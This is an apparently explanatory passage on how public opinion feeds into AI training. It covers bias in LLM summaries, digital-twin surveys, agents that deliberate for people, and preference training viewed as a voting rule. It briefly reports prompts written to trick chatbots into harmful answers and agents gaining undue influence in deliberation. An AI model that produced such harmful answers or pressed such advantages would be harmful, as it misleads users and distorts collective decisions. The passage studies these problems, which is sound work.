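In Anthropic's project, three people could merge the statements by hand because fewer than half of the 275 had passed the cutoff. With 100,000 statements, a company would almost certainly use a language model. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023), which the makers of Polis wrote with researchers at Anthropic, explored this approach and found that the limit on how much text a model could process at once noticeably reduced the quality of the results. Models can now process far more text, but it is still unclear whether they summarise fairly.

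In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Zhu and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions, and had 18 models summarise them. Another 4,500 people wrote their own opinion and rated how well a summary reflected it. The researchers used these ratings to train a smaller program, which then scored every summary against every opinion.

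To find minority views, the researchers converted each opinion into numbers that represent its meaning and picked out the ones least like the others. Summaries from all 18 models reflected these opinions less well. The average gap was 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.001 for randomly chosen opinions. A gap of 0.036 is about 0.3 of a point on the five-point scale that the human raters used, so the bias is consistent but modest. It was larger on a question about tariffs, where people who believed that most Americans disagreed with them scored up to 0.08 lower, or about 0.6 of a point.

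These two ways of defining a minority picked out almost entirely different people. For example, someone who wrote that tariffs help to restart conversations about race didn't know their view was unusual, while someone who was unsure about tariffs felt alone even though many others were unsure too. A developer that wants to protect minority views has to decide which kind of minority it means, and a fix for one kind may not help the other.

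The scoring program's results warrant caution because they correlated at only about 0.5 with human raters' scores, though general-purpose models did much worse. The program may also have more trouble matching unusual opinions to a summary that covers them, in which case some of the gap comes from the scoring. A short summary can't include every view held by one person in 300, so a gap of zero would not be the right target.

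Scores rose as models were given more opinions to summarise, but levelled off at about 100. The evidence on whether the order of contributions matters is mixed. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites the study by Zhu and colleagues as showing that it does, but they found no consistent effect in the two models they checked. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) did find an effect in European Parliament debates, where all five models tested gave too little space to people who spoke in the middle. Speeches are much longer than survey answers, which may explain the difference.

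Summarising the debate in parts and then combining the parts corrected this in every model. It did not correct another bias, against speakers of languages with less training text, even when the models worked from official translations. Most of the models also covered left-of-centre speakers more fully than others. A company that lets people in 19 countries explain themselves in their own languages, as OpenAI did, would need to check for both biases.

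## Language models answering in place of people

Developers can openly use synthetic respondents, discussed earlier as a form of survey fraud, in place of people. A developer tells a language model to answer as a 45-year-old nurse in Ohio, then as a retired farmer in Texas, and so on, and tallies the answers as it would in a survey. It doesn't have to recruit participants, pay them or wait for them. It could put every draft of a constitution to the same thousand synthetic adults overnight, whereas a human panel would soon tire of this.

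### From a backstory to a digital twin

The simplest synthetic respondent gets only a short demographic description. If the model knows how opinion varies with such traits, the developer can estimate support for option A by adding up the following product over all profiles:

(share of the population with a profile) × (the model's probability of A for that profile)

The first factor comes from a census or a good survey, so it doesn't matter much that some groups write more of the internet than others. The accuracy of the result depends on the second factor.

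Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, tested the second factor with GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020. They wrote first-person backstories for participants in the American National Election Studies, an academic survey of voters, using traits such as race, age, party and church attendance. GPT-3 then completed a sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for". Its estimate of the Republican vote share differed from the real participants' share by about 1 percentage point in 2012, 4.5 points in 2016 and 6 points in 2020, after its training data ended.

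The model's answer matched the person's vote for 97 percent of strong partisans, but for only 53 to 62 percent of independents. Much of the success therefore probably came from the backstories, which already gave the person's party and ideology. Party is less useful for predicting answers to questions about chatbots, since the Anthropic Public Record found that it hardly divides Americans on most of them. Argyle and colleagues did not claim to simulate individuals. They recommended synthetic samples mainly for trying out questions before paying for human answers, and one of their three studies cost $29 to run.

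A digital twin is a synthetic respondent that represents one real person and draws on what that person has said before. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), 1,052 Americans each spent about two hours talking to an automated voice interviewer. They also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and answered it again two weeks later. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) gives the best-known result, which is that twins built from the interviews reached 85 percent of people's own consistency. A later version of the study, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the model, compares several kinds of twin on questions whose answers the researchers had withheld:

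| Basis for the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic traits | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

Giving everybody the most common answer, as in the first row, reaches 75 percent of people's own consistency without using any information about the individual, so 85 percent is less impressive than it sounds. On a scale where the most common answer scores 0 and people's own consistency scores 100, predictions from demographic traits score about 5, those from the interview score 50, and those from the interview and survey answers together score 67. A model can provide useful information about a particular person, but almost all of that information has to come from that person. Good twins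 therefore still require recruiting people, and Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of questions.

### Pew's twins of its own panel

Pew Research Center ran the most thorough test so far of whether twins can replace a survey. In 2026 it built twins of thousands of members of its American Trends Panel and gave them three surveys that the members had just answered. Pew Research Center built and questioned each twin as follows:

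1. The model received the member's demographic traits, including county, household income, religious attendance and recent votes.
2. It also received 71 answers from a survey the member had taken in 2025. One of these was about whether the growing use of AI in daily life is good or bad for society.
3. Another model, GPT-5.1, wrote an "expert reflection" on the profile, pointing out patterns that the member hadn't stated.
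4. Claude Opus 4.6 answered the survey as that member, one question at a time and in the order the member had seen, with its earlier answers added to the prompt.
5. Pew weighted the twins' answers as it weights those of real members.

This design isolates the model's error unusually well because the twins copy the people who took the survey. Any bias in who joined the panel affects both sets of answers, so the difference between them comes from the model.

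Across the three surveys, Pew Research Center found an average error of 12.4 percentage points. That is about the average error you would get by polling ten random people on a question that splits evenly.

| Group | January (6,700 twins) | March (3,398) | April (4,981) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 11.3 | 14.7 | 11.2 | 12.4 |
| Republicans and leaners | 15.1 | 16.6 | 16.4 | 16.1 |
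| Democrats and leaners | 12.2 | 16.7 | 11.9 | 13.6 |
| Black adults | 14.1 | 18.5 | 12.7 | 15.1 |
| White adults | 11.7 | 14.1 | 11.6 | 12.5 |

*Average error in percentage points*

Twins also did especially badly for people who rarely or never use the internet. This undermines an attractive argument for the method, that it could supply the views of people online surveys miss.

Some of the errors look like stereotypes. Among Hispanic adults, 97 percent of twins said they were likely to follow the World Cup, compared with 42 percent of people. Among Democrats, 86 percent of twins said it was bad for the country that some Americans have personal fortunes of a billion dollars or more, compared with 45 percent of people. A developer who relied on the twins would conclude that the two parties, and perhaps ethnic groups too, want very different things from a chatbot, even if they don't.

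Twins also missed changes in opinion. According to Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and 'timely and topical' questions* (2026), approval of Donald Trump fell from 37 percent in January to 34 percent in April. The twins' figure was 46 percent both times, close to the real figure from early 2025. A developer who repeats a synthetic survey every few months might conclude that public opinion is stable when the model has learned nothing new.

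Pew runs a human panel and so has some interest in this result, as does the survey company Verasight. But Verasight's report, *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* by Morris, Leff and Enns, suggests that twins can work for some questions. It reports that one system came within about 2 points of real polls on Trump's approval and on voting for Congress, but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Pollsters have published answers to questions about presidents for decades but have seldom asked whether a chatbot should name the better-argued side of a dispute, so twins would probably also do badly on questions about a model's behaviour.

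### How a plurality becomes near-unanimity

Pew Research Center asked whether the United States or China benefits more from trade between them. Among adults, 42 percent said China, 24 percent said both equally, 10 percent said the United States and 19 percent weren't sure. Pew found that 98 percent of the twins said China.

A model can estimate a population's views very badly even if it knows what each kind of person tends to think and makes the best guess about each individual. Suppose 60 percent of people with a certain profile favour A. The best guess about any one of them is A, and a model that always guesses A will be right about 60 percent of them. But its answers will show 100 percent of the group favouring A.

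*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) shows the problem in a simpler setting. A model asked to draw one of two outcomes gave the same one in all 200 attempts. When asked to describe the distribution, it correctly gave the probabilities as 70 and 30 percent.

This explanation covers only part of what Pew found, because the twins sometimes agreed on an answer that most people didn't give. For example, 77 percent of twins said that Canada had been getting weaker in recent years, against 23 percent of adults. Twins also chose "not sure" less often than people did, 4 percent of the time against 16 percent on opinion questions that offered it, according to Pew Research Center's *How synthetic respondents express certainty and factual knowledge* (2026). A deliberative panel might help undecided people most, but a synthetic survey mostly leaves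 them out.

Weighting corrects a sample with too many of one kind of person, but Pew's twins already had the right mix of people and still gave the wrong answers. If 98 percent of graduate twins and 98 percent of other twins choose China, the total is 98 percent however much each group counts. Lowering the total to 42 percent would require counting each dissenting twin about 68 times as heavily as the others, and only someone who already knew the true figure could choose that weight. Weighting also can't correct the result for an option that no twin picks, since any weight multiplied by zero is zero. On 47 percent of Pew's questions, at least one option attracted no twins, while every option in the human surveys attracted at least one person.

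An average error of 12 points understates the problem for a developer looking for minority views. A synthetic survey could easily miss a group of 3 percent who object strongly to a rule, and adding more twins wouldn't fix that.

### Two models, two publics

For the January survey, Pew also ran the same 6,700 twins on GPT-5.1. The average error was 13.3 points, compared with 11.4 for Claude Opus 4.6 in this comparison. The averages are close, but the models disagreed widely about what Americans think, as these figures from Pew Research Center show:

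| Opinion | Adults | Opus 4.6 twins | GPT-5.1 twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied with the way things are going in the country | 69% | 70% | 100% |
| There are clear solutions to most big issues | 56% | 25% | 57% |
| Abortion should be illegal in all or most cases | 39% | 37% | 53% |
| Approve of Trump very strongly (his 2024 voters) | 65% | 46% | 88% |

GPT-5.1 favoured the ends of a scale, such as "extremely", while Opus 4.6 favoured the middle. The two models got almost entirely different questions right, and Pew found no subject on which either was reliably better. A developer with a new question therefore can't tell which model's answer to trust without asking people. The developer would probably use its own model, whose answers may also reflect the opinions it expresses by default.

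Pew notes that newer models could do better, but the evidence for steady improvement is mixed. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) found that synthetic samples from GPT-5.4 still differed meaningfully from human ones. In the study by Park and colleagues, Opus 5.5 twins given only demographic traits produced answers that were 30 percent less spread out than people's, while twins using the much older GPT-4o showed little of this narrowing. Adding the interviews and survey answers reduced the narrowing with Opus 5.5 to 13 percent.

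### Agents that deliberate for people

A language model can also speak for someone who has just told it what they want. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that each interview one person about a question and then argue for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, think this could let people contribute to far more decisions than they have time for. It might also let people influence decisions that involve confidential information, which a company could show to an agent but not to the public.

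In their experiment, 746 Americans from an online panel divided budgets among four priorities in AI safety. On privacy, for example, the priorities included limits on government surveillance and people's ownership of their data. Each participant went through three processes in random order, each with a different topic:

| Process | What happened | Average rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | The participant argued with four AI agents playing invented people | 7.6 |
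| Pluralistic agents | An agent interviewed the participant and took their place in the discussion | 6.9 |
| Single AI | One model interviewed the participant and wrote the policy alone | 6.1 |

Participants preferred taking part themselves to having an agent, and preferred having an agent to leaving everything to one model. The researchers report that agents closed 68 percent of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct discussion, and 82 percent of the gap in perceived fairness. The satisfaction figure comes from a questionnaire after each process, on which agents scored 0.26 standard deviations above the single model and direct discussion scored 0.38 above it. The study also measured satisfaction in two other ways, and the same calculation gives lower figures for these, about 58 percent for the direct comparison and 40 percent for the ratings participants gave during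 the process.

Even people who took part themselves talked to four machines, and no process in the experiment brought people together. When the researchers asked participants to compare agents with a discussion among humans, opinion split evenly. Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately, though one complained that the agent "was steamrolled". They changed their own budgets by an average of 15.4 points in direct discussion and 13.9 when an agent spoke for them. The difference is small, but someone who sends an agent has less chance to change their mind, which is much of the point of deliberation.

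### What gives an agent influence

Before involving real people, Anthis and colleagues ran simulations with synthetic people to find out whether agents represent everyone equally well. At first, the agents wrote policies in ordinary language on how to govern large groups of AI agents. In all 1,000 deliberations, the agents agreed at the earliest possible moment, and the synthetic people were readily satisfied. A human group that agreed so quickly would probably have written something vague, so the researchers switched to budgets, where more money for one priority means less for another.

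They then ran 5,947 budget deliberations and measured each agent's influence by comparing the final budget with what its synthetic person had wanted. Suppose a person wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent among four priorities, and the group settles on 25 percent for each. The differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15 points. Half their sum is 20, so the similarity is 100 minus 20, or 80 out of 100.

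Agents had more influence if their instructions told them to write longer messages, cooperate less or state the budget they wanted in numbers. Honest numbers worked better than exaggerated ones. Agents that spoke later also had more influence. An instruction to argue more analytically had no significant effect. Agents that ran on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those on any of the other four models, and agents on Mistral Large had less.

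The data include almost 30,000 agents, so even slight advantages would be statistically significant. The results are therefore better evidence that the advantages exist than that they would change many decisions. Even slight advantages are unfair, because nobody deserves more say over a chatbot for having a wordier agent or a more expensive model. Organisers can standardise the length of messages, rotate the speaking order and give everyone the same model. But when the researchers repeated the experiment with only Gemini models, the effects of instructions and speaking order remained. People who know how to instruct an agent would keep an advantage unless the organisers wrote the instructions. About 80 percent of the human participants were moderately or extremely worried about this kind of manipulation.

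### Predicting people and representing them

Pew's twins and DeepMind's agents use similar technology for different purposes. A synthetic survey like Pew's predicts how people would answer a question nobody has asked them, while a representative agent like DeepMind's brings what people have said on a subject into discussions they can't attend.

Models seem to predict opinion best when plenty of survey data already exist and the developer asks for percentages instead of individual answers. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* describes a small model trained on survey data. On the kinds of opinion surveys it had seen in training, about 6 percent of its predicted answers would have to move to another option to match the real results. It predicted the direction of differences between groups correctly about 84 percent of the time. The evidence is weaker for less familiar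 populations. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a test on a large European survey in which the typical correlation between simulated and real national averages was 0.52, and accuracy varied widely between questions.

Predictions can also make a human survey more precise. Suppose a developer asks 500 randomly chosen people about a rule and has twins of them and of many thousands of others. It can use the 500 people's answers to measure the twins' error and correct the overall twin result. If the twins' answers correlate with people's at 0.5, the best correction removes a quarter of the variance in the estimate, making the 500 people as informative as about 667. This depends on having a good sample of people who answered the actual question. Without one, the developer can't detect an error such as a twin result of 98 percent when the public's would have been 42 percent.

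A synthetic survey is therefore reasonable for testing whether a question is clear or for guessing which of 200 draft principles to include in a survey of people. The results from Pew and Verasight don't support using one to decide what a population values, especially on a new subject.

The evidence for representation is better, mainly because the person supplies the view. Park and colleagues found that a twin given only a person's demographic traits agreed with that person 61 percent of the time and with a generic twin, based on nobody in particular, 75 percent of the time. Given the interview and survey answers, the twin agreed with the person 73 percent of the time and with the generic twin 64 percent. But Pew's twins had 71 earlier answers and still did badly, so general information about a person isn't enough. DeepMind's agents asked people about the subject under discussion, which leaves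 much less to guess.

Even so, the DeepMind study mostly measured how people felt about being represented. The researchers acknowledge that the task was so simple that it is hard to tell whether the group's decisions changed, and nobody has compared what agents agree on with what the same people would have agreed on in person. Agents also represent only people who have been recruited, so all the problems of choosing a sample remain. A developer using agents could reduce the risk of misrepresentation by showing each person what their agent had accepted and letting them reject it. OpenAI did not include such a check when it inferred rules from people's rankings in 2025.

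## Whether the trained model reflects the people who were asked

Even if a developer asks a good sample clear questions, the trained model may not behave as those people wanted. Training merges their answers again, and hardly any project has gone back to the public to check the result.

### Preference training as a voting rule

A reward model gives each response one score. It has no information about who the raters were or why they chose as they did, so when they disagree, training fits the single set of scores that best matches all their choices. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the data. They prove that when there is hidden context, standard preference training ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by the share of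 comparisons it would win, averaged over all the other responses.

Suppose raters compare three chatbot responses to a disputed political question. Response A sets out the positions and declines to choose, B sets them out and names the better-argued one, and C names one without giving arguments. Of every 100 raters, 55 rank them A, B, C and 45 rank them B, C, A. A first place earns 2 points and a second place earns 1.

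| Response | Points from the 55 | Points from the 45 | Total | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110 | 0 | 110 | 55% |
| B | 55 | 90 | 145 | 72.5% |
| C | 0 | 45 | 45 | 22.5% |

B wins, although a majority prefers A to both B and C. Fitting the usual formula to these votes gives B a score about 0.53 higher than A's, which implies that 63 percent of raters prefer B to A, when only 45 percent do.

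The error arises because the best-fitting scores make each response's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. B has the most wins, since everyone prefers it to C, so it needs the highest score. With only one number per response, the reward model can't represent that B always beats C but loses to A.

A developer might well prefer B as a compromise, since nobody ranks it last, while 45 percent rank A last. It is more worrying that the result depends on C, which nobody ranks first. If raters never compare B with C, the same calculation puts A on top. A developer therefore helps to pick the winner, probably without meaning to, when it decides which responses raters will see.

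The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all the responses, and a reward model that can give any response any score. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly. An election also has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a chatbot can produce endless responses and changes as it trains. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) credits Dai and Fleisig with pointing out this mismatch. The theorem is therefore more useful for anticipating the kind of mistake training might produce than for predicting what a particular chatbot will do.

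Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. If the 55 raters who prefer A falsely put B last, A gets 110 points, C gets 100 and B gets 90, so A wins. Ordinary paid raters have little reason to do this, but a pressure group might. Under a rule called random dictatorship, a lottery picks one rater and follows that person's ranking, so nobody gains by lying. Here it would choose A 55 percent of the time and B 45 percent. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses random dictatorship as its main example of a rule with this property.

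A written constitution doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Anthropic's method applied one principle to each comparison and pooled the results, which is like pooling judgments from raters who disagree. A response that scores fairly well under most principles can therefore beat one that scores higher under most of them.

### How strongly people feel

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a government grant for students from low-income families. Suppose 80 percent of users lose 1 point of satisfaction when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20 percent gain 20 points. Mentioning the grant raises average satisfaction by 3.2 points, but users choose the response without it in 80 percent of comparisons, so preference training teaches the chatbot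 to leave it out.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average satisfaction from comparisons alone. They also warn that a chatbot that follows whoever feels most strongly could be dangerous.

People's choices reveal something about how strongly they feel if they choose less consistently when they care less. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) assume this in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. In their model, each person values each response between 0 and 1, and a number β describes how reliably the person picks the response they value more. At β = 5, a person who values one response at 1 and the other at 0 picks the first more than 99 percent of the time. If the two values differ by only 0.1, the person picks the better response 62 percent of the time.

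Distortion here means the best possible average satisfaction divided by the average that the trained model achieves. Metric distortion, used earlier for panels, compares total distances instead. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below (β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β). At β = 5 that bound is about 2.5, so even the best method could leave average satisfaction at about 40 percent of the best possible.

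Standard preference training can do much worse. Its worst case is at least about twice that limit when β is large, and can grow exponentially with β if the developer keeps the model close to its original version, as developers normally do. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mix of responses that no other mix would beat in a head-to-head vote. Gölz and colleagues show that its guarantee stays at the limit in both settings. In the example with three responses, it would choose A every time. Nobody has shown that real raters come near these worst cases, but they are a reason not to assume that a model trained on everybody's ratings must at least be good on average.

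A developer can keep a record of disagreement in the ratings. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each response a range of scores rather than one. They tested them on a public Anthropic dataset in which raters judged half the pairs of responses for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The data given to the models didn't label which half a pair came from. The responses explained 89 and 77 percent of the variation in scores when the researchers used each half separately, but 53 percent when they combined the halves, so the conflict between the two criteria was visible in the data.

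The range also helped with prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on both halves scored the harmful response higher 25 percent of the time. A model that scored each response by the bottom of its range did so 13 percent of the time, and was only slightly worse at recognising helpful answers. A developer could use the same method to find the questions that divide its raters, and then ask the public about them.

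### The model trained on the public constitution

Anthropic trained two models to find out what its public constitution changed. One used the public's 75 principles and the other used the company's own. Everything else was the same, including the random seed, so any difference between the models should come from the principles.

| Test | What it measures | Public | Company's own |
|---|---|---|---|
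| MMLU | knowledge across many subjects | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness | raters' choices in live conversations | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness | the same | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

The first two rows show that the public's principles didn't make the model less able. The other two use Elo scores, a system from chess. Raters picked the response they preferred, and a higher score means more wins. Huang and colleagues describe the last row inconsistently, labeling it "harmfulness" in their table and "harmlessness" in their text, then explaining it as meaning that people found the company's model slightly more *helpful*. Given how the scores work, raters most likely judged the company's model slightly more harmless. Either way, the gap is small. A 22-point difference corresponds to winning about 53 percent of comparisons, and Huang and colleagues call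 it only just statistically significant.

The clearest difference was in social bias. This was measured with BBQ, a test that consists of questions about people without enough information to answer them, and measures whether the model falls back on a stereotype. The public model showed less bias on all nine dimensions tested. The improvement was comparatively large on disability, possibly because the public's list has a principle on accessibility for disabled people and the company's has none.

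The public model's answers to survey questions on political opinions were 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to those of Americans in every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model more often declined to give an opinion, probably because of the principles on impartiality. If so, the lower score could be a success, since people who ask for an impartial chatbot aren't asking for one that shares their views.

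Huang and colleagues acknowledge that none of these tests measured whether the model followed the public's principles. They do give examples consistent with it doing so. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. But two of the researchers wrote the prompts after reading both constitutions, to bring out differences, so the examples don't show how common such differences are.

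The training may have limited the principles' effect. Both models were trained on the same set of harmful requests, which would often involve a principle about avoiding harm but seldom one about clear explanations or accessibility. Huang and colleagues suggest that prompts suited to the public's principles might have worked better.

### Comparing a model's opinions with the public's

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) tested models' political opinions with OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions that Pew had asked its American Trends Panel. The test compares how a model's answers are spread across the options with how people's answers were. Answers from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the time, showed more than 99 percent approval of Joe Biden, and such models tended to give only the dominant view of certain groups. *Towards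 Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to international surveys with the GlobalOpinionQA dataset. The tested model's default answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries.

Those models are long out of date, though Pew's digital twins showed a similar narrowing in 2026. Multiple-choice answers may also be a poor guide to how a model writes to its users. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) therefore compares the responses people prefer with those models produce. The preferences of 15,000 people in five countries varied much more than the responses of 21 models.

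That lack of variety also spoils the data for preference training. Developers usually get the responses for a comparison by running one model several times. If all four responses to a question about a family quarrel advise the user to put their own wishes first, a rater who thinks duty to parents matters more can only choose the best-written one, so the developer learns about her taste in style. Adding more raters like her or weighting their answers wouldn't help, because the response they want isn't among the options.

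To address this, the researchers ask the model for responses that differ from one another. They used this method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of almost 200,000 comparisons from the same five countries. OpenAI did something similar in 2025 when it wrote responses to reflect different opinions. This helps, but only partly, because whoever writes the instructions still decides which differences to include.

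### Training on a representative panel

If unrepresentative raters produce an unrepresentative model, a developer could choose raters the way organisers choose a citizens' assembly. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tried this with the ratings in PRISM, an international dataset of conversations with chatbots. They set quotas to match American adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. They then used LEXIMIN, an algorithm for selecting citizens' assemblies, to create a lottery among possible panels of 145 raters, the largest size that could meet the quotas.

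They used the lottery in two ways. The "hard panel" method draws one panel and trains the model only on those 145 people's choices. The "soft panel" method keeps all 1,394 raters but weights each by their chance of selection. In theory, the soft panel equals the average of the hard panel over all the panels the lottery might draw, because a rater who would be on a tenth of the panels gets a tenth of a panel member's weight.

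The researchers trained small versions of Meta's Llama, the largest with 8 billion parameters, and tested them against Anthropic's public constitution. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each of the 75 principles and ranked the models' answers to each question five times. Average scores could range from 0, for a model that always ranked last, to 4, for one that always ranked first.

| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Times the model saw each one | Average score |
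|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | about 20 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's own sample of Americans | 230 | 9,541 | about 12 | 2.12 |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | about 2 | 2.01 |
| All raters, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | none | none | none | 1.49 |

*Results for the largest model; the fourth column follows from the number of training steps*

The models ranked in the same order at all three sizes. In direct comparisons, the hard panel's model beat the model trained on all raters 61.8 percent of the time and the model trained on PRISM's Americans 57.6 percent. The soft panel's model beat the model trained on all raters 52.0 percent of the time.

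The gap between the hard and soft panels casts doubt on Sana and colleagues' conclusion that representative raters produce a model closer to the public's values. If representativeness caused the improvement, the soft panel should do about as well as a typical hard panel, but it gained 2 points over an even split while the hard panel gained 12. So most of the hard panel's advantage must come from something else, such as a lucky draw or the way the model trained. The researchers drew only one panel, and their margins of error cover variation in the judge's rankings but not in who was on the panel.

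Repeated training on the same data is a plausible explanation. All the models took the same number of training steps, so those with less data saw it more often, and the ranking follows the number of repetitions exactly. Sana and colleagues retrained the two models with the smallest datasets for fewer steps, so that training altered them no more than the others, and the order didn't change. But those models still saw each comparison roughly 12 and 7 times. A better test would be to train a model in the same way on data from 145 raters picked without quotas.

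The panel was also less American than readers might expect from its quotas. Only 56 of its 145 members were in the United States, and 27 were in Britain. A British Protestant with a degree can fill a place meant for an American one, but may have quite different views on guns, health care or free speech. The panel's model scored higher on a measure meant to represent American values, even though the panel probably doesn't represent Americans better than PRISM's own American sample does.

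The public constitution is also a weak yardstick. It came from one screened sample and left out the most divisive statements. Many of its principles are about qualities such as honesty, clarity and friendliness, so a model that writes better answers would score higher on most of them, whoever its raters were. GPT-5.2 both wrote the questions and judged the answers, so its preferences affect the result twice. Its five rankings for each question agreed well, which shows only that it judged consistently. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of training data changes a model's behaviour, but weak evidence that matching a population's demographics brings the model closer to that population's values.

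### One default, a mirror or a model that adapts

All these tests assume some idea of what it means for a model to reflect people who disagree. Suppose again that 60 percent of users want a chatbot to set out the positions on a political question and 40 percent want it to name the better-argued one. The developer has at least three options.

| Design | What the chatbot does | Users who get what they want |
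|---|---|---|
| One default | always sets out the positions | 60% |
| Mirror | sets them out 60% of the time and names one 40% of the time, at random | 52% |
| Adaptation | guesses or asks what each user wants | up to 100% |

A model that gives each response as often as people favor it matches the spread of opinion perfectly but satisfies the fewest people, because many users get the response that someone else wanted. If users split 60–40 between two responses, it satisfies 52% of them (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). It could also treat the same user differently from one day to the next. OpinionQA scores models by how closely they match the spread, so a developer that trained for a high score would be aiming at a design that few users would choose. Mirroring opinion makes more sense when a user asks about the spread itself, such as how Americans feel about abortion. Describing the main views by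 default is another way to include everyone, though it won't satisfy someone who wants a recommendation.

Adaptation does better than the default here if the chatbot guesses a user's preference correctly more than 60 percent of the time, and users can also tell it what they prefer. But some people want things that a chatbot shouldn't provide, and providing them may harm others. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* says that its dataset should help models represent many preferences but is not a recommendation to follow all of them. The public might reasonably have more say over the limits of adaptation than over how chatbots adapt within those limits.

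A chatbot that adapts may also hold people to their old views, which Tomašev and colleagues call value lock-in. At each step in their model, the assistant closes a fixed fraction of the gap between its record of a user's values and the user's actual values. If the fraction is a tenth and the user's values move steadily, the record stays ten steps behind. They also describe a "trust trap". People in the model use an assistant more when it agrees with them, so a user and an assistant can stay close to each other while both lose touch with changes around them. High satisfaction would then be weak evidence that the assistant serves the user well.

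### Checking with a fresh sample

The most direct way to find out whether a model reflects a population is to ask people who had no part in making it. A reasonable check would go like this:

1. The developer draws a new sample from the same target population and announces in advance what result would count as failure.
2. Participants read the rules in their final wording, and judge the whole list as well as single rules.
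3. They see responses from the new model and from a twin trained without the public's rules, without knowing which is which. The questions include ones on which people disagree.
4. They say which response follows the rules better and which they would want.
5. The developer publishes the results for each group, not just the total.

New participants matter because the original votes overstate support for the rules that won. Some statements near the cutoff for Anthropic's constitution probably got in by chance, and a new sample would tend to rate those lower. The twin model matters because people may like a response for reasons unrelated to the rules. Such reasons may also explain some of the 80 percent agreement in OpenAI's figure.

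Asking about both rules and behaviour helps to locate a fault.

| Rules | Behaviour | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| accepted | accepted | no fault found |
| accepted | rejected | the rules are too vague, or training didn't make the model follow them |
| rejected | accepted | the wording is poor, or the good behaviour comes from other training |
| rejected | rejected | the project went wrong earlier, in choosing people, asking them or condensing their answers |

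A modest survey would be enough to compare the two models. If 1,000 people each make one comparison, the margin of error is about 3 points. Checking 75 rules separately would need a larger survey, because even 10 judgements from each person would give only about 133 per rule, with a margin of error of nearly 9 points.

A small study, *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026), covers part of this question. The researchers used language models to write two constitutions of ten principles each. The models inferred the first from which responses raters had preferred. For the second, they also used the raters' stated reasons and what people in PRISM had said they wanted from AI. The researchers recruited 101 people through Prolific and asked 51 of them to compare the two constitutions. For themselves, 41 preferred the second and 10 preferred the first. As rules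 for AI across the United States, 40 preferred the second and 10 preferred the first, with one tie.

The other 50 people rated principles one at a time, and the advantage disappeared. Average agreement was above 4 out of 5 for both lists, and the first list's principles scored slightly higher on fairness. But the first list was almost entirely advice on style, such as using clear paragraphs, and left out the second list's instructions to be accurate, impartial and careful about harm. People who see one sensible principle at a time can't notice that another is missing. Anthropic's participants also voted on statements one at a time, and nobody asked them about the finished list.

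The study's participants never saw what a model trained on either list would do. The researchers trained a model on each list and read the answers to 100 dangerous or offensive prompts themselves, because they thought it wrong to show this material to paid participants. They found harmful or violent suggestions in 37 percent of answers from the model trained on the first list and 11 percent from the model trained on the second. Yet the two models scored almost the same on MMLU and BBQ, two of the tests Anthropic had used, so standard tests can miss a difference that most people would care about.

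Bell and colleagues regard their constitution as only a candidate and say developers should have the people concerned discuss and ratify it before training a model on it. A vote on the text alone still wouldn't cover how the model behaves. OpenAI's 2026 follow-up came closer to covering behaviour by having some new people rank responses, but those people didn't judge the rules.
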